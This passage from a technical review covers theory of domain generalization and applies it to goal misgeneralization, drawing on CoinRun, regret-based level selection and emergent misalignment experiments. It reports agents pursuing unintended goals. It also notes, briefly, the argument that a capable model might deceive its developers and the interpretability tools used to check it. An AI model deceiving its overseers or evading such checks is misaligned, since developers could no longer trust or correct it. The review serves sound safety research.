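To find how many domains this requires, they define the domain shattering dimension. A class of rules shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some rule has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in each domain of one part and above $\tau$ in each domain of the other. To shatter two hospitals, for example, the class must contain four rules: one that works at both, one that works at neither, one that works only at the first, and one that works only at the second. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. When $d$ is large, a rule's success in some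 domains is weak evidence of how it will do in others.

The main theorem assumes that some rule in the class has an error somewhat below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, and that the learner can estimate each rule's error accurately in each training domain. For $n$ training domains drawn at random, the chosen rule $\hat h$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{D}\big[\operatorname{err}_D(\hat h)>\tau\big]\le O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

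where $D$ is a new domain from the same source of random domains. Apart from constants and logarithms, limiting failures to a share $\gamma$ of new domains takes about $d/\gamma$ training domains. For $d=10$ and $\gamma=5\%$, that is 200.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer domains in general, although the bound applies to a slightly stricter threshold and sometimes requires adding a few domains to the family. The dimension $d$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It can be much smaller, and is at most 1 if every rule has nearly the same error in all the domains. Like the VC dimension, $d$ is generally hard to calculate, so there is no easy way to work out how many hospitals a given network needs.

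### When the right label depends on the domain

ERM can also fail because no single rule is right everywhere. This happens under posterior drift, for example when two people disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest possible error of three kinds of classifier. A pooled classifier sees only the input $x$, a domain-informed one also sees some description $m$ of the domain, and a fully informed one knows the domain exactly. Their lowest possible errors always satisfy

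$$R^*_{\text{pool}}\ge R^*_{\text{DI}}\ge R^*_{\text{full}},$$

because a classifier can ignore information it doesn't need.

How much the description helps depends on how often it changes the best answer and how much confidence that answer deserves. Let $f^*_{\text{pool}}$ and $f^*_{\text{DI}}$ be the best pooled and domain-informed classifiers. The margin $\gamma(x,m)$ is the probability of the most likely label, given $x$ and $m$, minus that of the second most likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that

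$$\mathbb E\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf 1_{f^*_{\text{pool}}\ne f^*_{\text{DI}}}\big]\ \le\ R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{DI}}\ \le\ \Pr\big[f^*_{\text{pool}}\ne f^*_{\text{DI}}\big].$$

Suppose half of all readers call a sentence positive with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2. Overall, 55% of readers call it positive, so the best pooled answer is "positive", with an error of 45%. A classifier that knows which group each reader belongs to is wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second, or 15% on average, a gain of 30 points. The lower bound is also 30 points, because the two classifiers disagree for half the readers and the margin for those readers is 0.6. The upper bound is 50 points.

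This bound implies a simpler one. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and the best answers for two independently drawn descriptions differ with probability at least $\epsilon$, the gain is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$, which is 15 points in the example.

Pooling is optimal when one classifier is the best possible in every domain. Even then, a description of the domain can help if the model is too simple to represent that classifier. This gain disappears as the model becomes more flexible.

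Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving ERM a description of the domain as an extra input. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Description of the domain | ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, whole language model trained | Annotator's profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Sentiment, frozen features and small neural network | Annotator's profile | 55.1 | 78.5 |
| Sentiment, frozen features and linear classifier | Annotator's profile | 45.9 | 46.4 |
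| Amazon star ratings, average | 20 other reviews by the reviewer | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Amazon star ratings, 10th percentile | 20 other reviews by the reviewer | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| PACS, small CLIP network | Image style in words | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| PACS, large CLIP network | Image style in words | 98.6 | 98.6 |

In the sentiment task, people rated sentences on a five-point scale and disagreed about 40% of the time. IRM, CORAL and Group DRO, which use domain labels only in training, scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than ERM. The linear classifier gained almost nothing from the profile because it can only use it to shift its scores by the same amount for every sentence. To benefit from the profile, a model has to interpret the same sentence differently for different readers.

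The 41-point gain may overstate the gain for new people. The profile's twelve entries, including age, income, region and politics, could nearly identify an individual. Zhu and colleagues say that the test reviewers were unseen in training, but do not say this of the test annotators. If some annotators appear in both the training and test sets, the model could have learned their personal habits.

The Amazon test is cleaner, and its gains are just over one point. ERM's average accuracy there has an uncertainty of 1.1 points, so even these gains are not certain. On PACS, the description usually helped large networks less than small ones, as the theory predicts, but not always. With DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained without labels, the gains were 1.6, 2.7 and 0.8 points from smallest to largest.

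### How the theorems fit the experiments

The result on pooling helps explain why ERM is hard to beat on ordinary photographs. A dog has the same label in a sketch and in a photo, so a pooled classifier could in principle be the best one in every domain. But the result concerns the best possible classifier, and ERM has to find a good one from a few domains. ERM left room for improvement on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, and CORAL, which also predicts from the input alone, could have found a better classifier. The result therefore cannot explain why the two methods score so close together.

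Zhu and colleagues also cite Gouk and colleagues, who concluded that under common assumptions no method that predicts from the input alone can fundamentally improve on ERM's worst-case performance. A method can still beat ERM on particular problems, as CORAL did on Spawrious.

The threshold for IRM is consistent with some of the experiments. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two source domains, which is enough to meet the linear threshold, and IRM did find better networks there. The real-image datasets in DomainBed have only three to five source domains, which is probably too few. But the threshold may not matter much there, because the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured contain almost no correlation shift for IRM to correct. A shortage of domains also doesn't easily explain IRM's low score on iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras.

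Few benchmarks meet the conditions of the domain shattering theorem. Photos, art and cartoons are not a random sample of image styles, and three domains are far too few for a useful guarantee. A large network can also fit every training example, which makes its training error a poor estimate of its true error. DomainBed reports average accuracy, so ERM would not score lower just because its rule worked better on some domains than others. Group DRO's poor results on DomainBed do not contradict the theorem, and its successes on subpopulation shift come from problems where both training and evaluation focus on the worst group.

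Posterior drift is mostly absent from the image benchmarks, but it occurs in FEMNIST. Adaptive risk minimization, which uses unlabeled samples from each writer to describe the domain, beat ERM on that dataset.

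## What the record implies for goal misgeneralization

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Like a classifier that relies on background color, it has learned something that worked in training but fails elsewhere. The poor record of domain generalization methods therefore suggests that a better training algorithm may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. The benchmarks mostly test classifiers, so this conclusion depends partly on an analogy between classifiers and agents.

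### The CoinRun experiment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

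The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward.

In a further test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so its goal was apparently to move right, not to reach the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

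Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so success rates need a baseline. In a *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the standard agent reached the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random reached it in 55.5%.

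### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of ability

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule $d$ without aiming at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

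The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. Under this definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, the definition correctly classified a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed and mostly random wandering as not goal-directed. The calculation is impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

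*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. One of its examples is an agent trained to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When later paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and scored far worse than random behavior. It kept following even though its inputs included its past rewards, which were now mostly penalties.

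Nobody had designed that agent to fail this way. Shah and colleagues note that they deliberately designed many of their other examples, so those examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

### From benchmark results to goals

The argument from the benchmarks has four steps:

1. Training data often fit several goals.
2. The training algorithm has to choose among those goals.
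3. Algorithms designed to choose well under a shift have seldom beaten standard training.
4. Developers should therefore not rely on the algorithm alone to produce the intended goal.

Armstrong and colleagues come close to making this argument. They cite the DomainBed results when discussing goal misgeneralization, but then present a new algorithm as a solution.

Experiments have shown directly that training data can fit several goals. In CoinRun the two goals fit equally well, but an agent can also learn a goal that fits only closely. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It is not known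 how often real training data leave the goal this unclear.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data did not favor color over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method. But an algorithm does not have to commit to one goal. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the data and asking a person when the models disagree, though such a system might ask too often.

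The claim that specialized algorithms rarely beat standard training comes from work on classifiers, and applying it to agents is an analogy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors, as IRM tries to do, might reduce goal misgeneralization, but they did not test this. In the original CoinRun setup, IRM would have no way to distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. The coin is at the end of every training level, so both goals earn full reward however one divides the levels into domains.

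When 2% of CoinRun's training levels have a moved coin, the problem resembles subpopulation shift, because the situation that matters is rare in training but does appear. Rebalancing and Group DRO often beat ERM on that kind of shift, so the evidence from classifiers is more encouraging for this version of CoinRun than the near-ties on DomainBed suggest.

### Objections to the analogy

Benchmarks measure classification accuracy, not goals. A network that mislabels a sketch may be unable to recognize it, which would not be goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues count spurious correlations in image classification as examples, such as a network that learns to detect snow instead of wolves. By that definition, Colored MNIST and Spawrious test something close to goal misgeneralization. But an agent's actions also affect what it sees next, and its critic can learn a different goal from the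 one the agent acts on, so a method could do better or worse on agents than on images.

The benchmarks may also lack the relevant shift. Moving the coin is a correlation shift, and DomainBed's real images contain almost no shift of that kind. CORAL's seven-point lead on Spawrious is more relevant evidence, and it favors specialized methods. Choosing a model would still be difficult, because if the coin is at the end of every validation level, an agent that runs right and one that seeks the coin can get the same score.

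A more practical objection is that developers can change the training environments, label new cases and watch the system in use, none of which domain generalization allows. Experiments with agents support this objection. When Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. However, someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before adding such levels, and a real task has many features that stay fixed throughout training. Watching the system in use can reveal a wrong goal, but developers still have to find a way to correct it.

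A capable model may represent the intended goal without pursuing it. Shah and colleagues argue that to deceive its developers about its goal, a model must know something about what they intended. Tools that examine its internal computation, or other models that evaluate it, might then detect the mismatch. The no-free-lunch argument does not rule out such detection, because the argument concerns what training data alone can determine. Shah and colleagues warn, however, that a model might learn to deceive these tools too.

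Last-layer retraining has worked against spurious correlations, which gives some hope for goal misgeneralization. If a model already represents the intended goal, a small amount of the right data might also be enough to make the model pursue it. But this is only an analogy, and a model may not represent the intended goal well. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates barely responded to the coin.

### Choosing training levels by regret

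Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to find the informative levels automatically. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the return it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. Minimax regret instead looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. In an invented example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the corner of 99% of them. The best possible return is 1 on every level.

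| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Average return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Finds the cheese, a little slowly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Average return favors the mouse that ignores the cheese, while minimax regret favors the one that finds it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the levels separate the two goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal. Minimax regret does not allow this, because a policy that sees the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. The best minimax regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

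They then compared standard training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods in three maze games. One method replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to them. The share of training levels that distinguished the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and they also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

Standard training misgeneralized until this share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods usually avoided this at smaller shares. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded at 1%. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each level, it was robust in every game at every share above zero.

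The exact value of the best possible return is available only in simple games. Without it, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. It had to estimate that value from the highest return so far, and an agent rarely earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce. When the training distribution contained no levels that separate the goals, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create such levels.

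These results are direct evidence that an algorithm can reduce goal misgeneralization, but the algorithm works by changing the training levels, which a domain generalization method cannot do. The algorithm assumes that developers can train on the informative levels and that the reward is correct on those levels.

The results also depend on good estimates of regret, which are hard to get. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) found that common estimates track the agent's success rate rather than regret, so training keeps returning to levels the agent has already mastered. In a navigation task with several robots, leading regret-based methods did no better than choosing levels at random.

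Rutherford and colleagues instead select levels with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This did better than random levels and existing methods in four environments. They did not test it on goal misgeneralization, where it could miss high-regret levels. If a mouse that always runs to the corner never finds the cheese on some level, then $p=0$ and the level gets the lowest possible score, although its regret is as high as possible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also found current regret estimates inadequate for identifying the hardest levels. Its new estimate improved every method of this kind that it tested.

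### Using unlabeled levels and one human choice

Armstrong and colleagues propose an algorithm, ACE, that collects images from 50 test levels without receiving any reward and forms two hypotheses about what earned reward in training. In CoinRun, the hypotheses corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. One version of the agent pursues the average of the two. In the other, a person chooses between two pictures, one for each hypothesis, and the agent trains further on the test levels with the chosen reward.

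| Agent | Test levels in which it reached the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Program that moves right with random jumps | 55.5 |
| Standard agent | 59.1 |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4 |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.7 |

Half of the 12.6-point gain over the standard agent required the human choice, and all of it required data from the test levels, so the method is closer to test-time adaptation than to domain generalization. The evidence is limited to one game and comes from the company that owns the method. The comparison did not include an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining coins an agent could have collected.

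### Comparisons in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded behavior. The closest counterpart to ERM is behavioral cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared behavioral cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods and two transformer-based methods. They trained the agents on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on 100 other levels.

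Behavioral cloning did best on the new levels, both when the recordings came from expert agents and when half came from weaker ones. It also had the highest test score in a simulated online shop, where agents had to follow new written instructions. When agents were trained and tested on a single level, with recordings of mixed quality, offline reinforcement learning did as well as behavioral cloning or better in most games.

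This looks like the DomainBed result, but the rival methods were designed mainly to avoid errors about actions missing from the recordings, not to handle new environments. With the mixed recordings, all the methods' scores also fell by about the same amount from training to test levels, so behavioral cloning did better mainly because it learned the training levels better. The scores also don't show which goal an agent learned. In ordinary CoinRun, one of the 16 games, the coin is at the end of the test levels too, so an agent could score well by learning either to get the coin or to reach the end.

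More varied data helped every method tested. Increasing the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, while keeping the amount of data constant, considerably improved performance on new levels. Using ten times as much data from the same 200 levels hardly helped, which is consistent with evidence from image models that the choice of data matters more than the amount.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, report a case where the training objective did matter. They trained a simulated robot arm with its shoulder at four points around a circle and tested it at other points. Adding rotated copies of the data helped most when training also penalized the network for responding differently to rotated versions of the same situation. The method depends on knowing in advance that rotation should make no difference, much as stain augmentation on Camelyon17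 depends on knowing how slides differ between hospitals.

### Language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. An important difference is that many of the datasets that produce emergent misalignment contain bad behavior, such as harmful advice, whereas in the CoinRun example of goal misgeneralization the reward was correct throughout training.

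Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers correctly when the question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels.

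Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The model kept the ability to answer the questions but stopped using it under the label it wasn't trained on. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

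They also analyzed what happens when several policies earn the same reward. Suppose a model follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$, and training changes only the probabilities. If $\bar R$ is the model's current average reward, then gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i(r_i-\bar R)-w_j(r_j-\bar R).$$

When $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest reward $r^*$, the right-hand side becomes $(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar R)$. This is positive if policy $i$ was initially more likely, so training increases its lead over $j$ until the policies that earn less reward have disappeared. If the intended goal and a wrong one earn equal reward, training in this simplified model favors whichever was already more likely, and pretraining could determine which one that is.

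Real training also changes the policies. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built Alice and Bob into the model, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like the one in their experiment. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often ordinary training selects a wrong goal.
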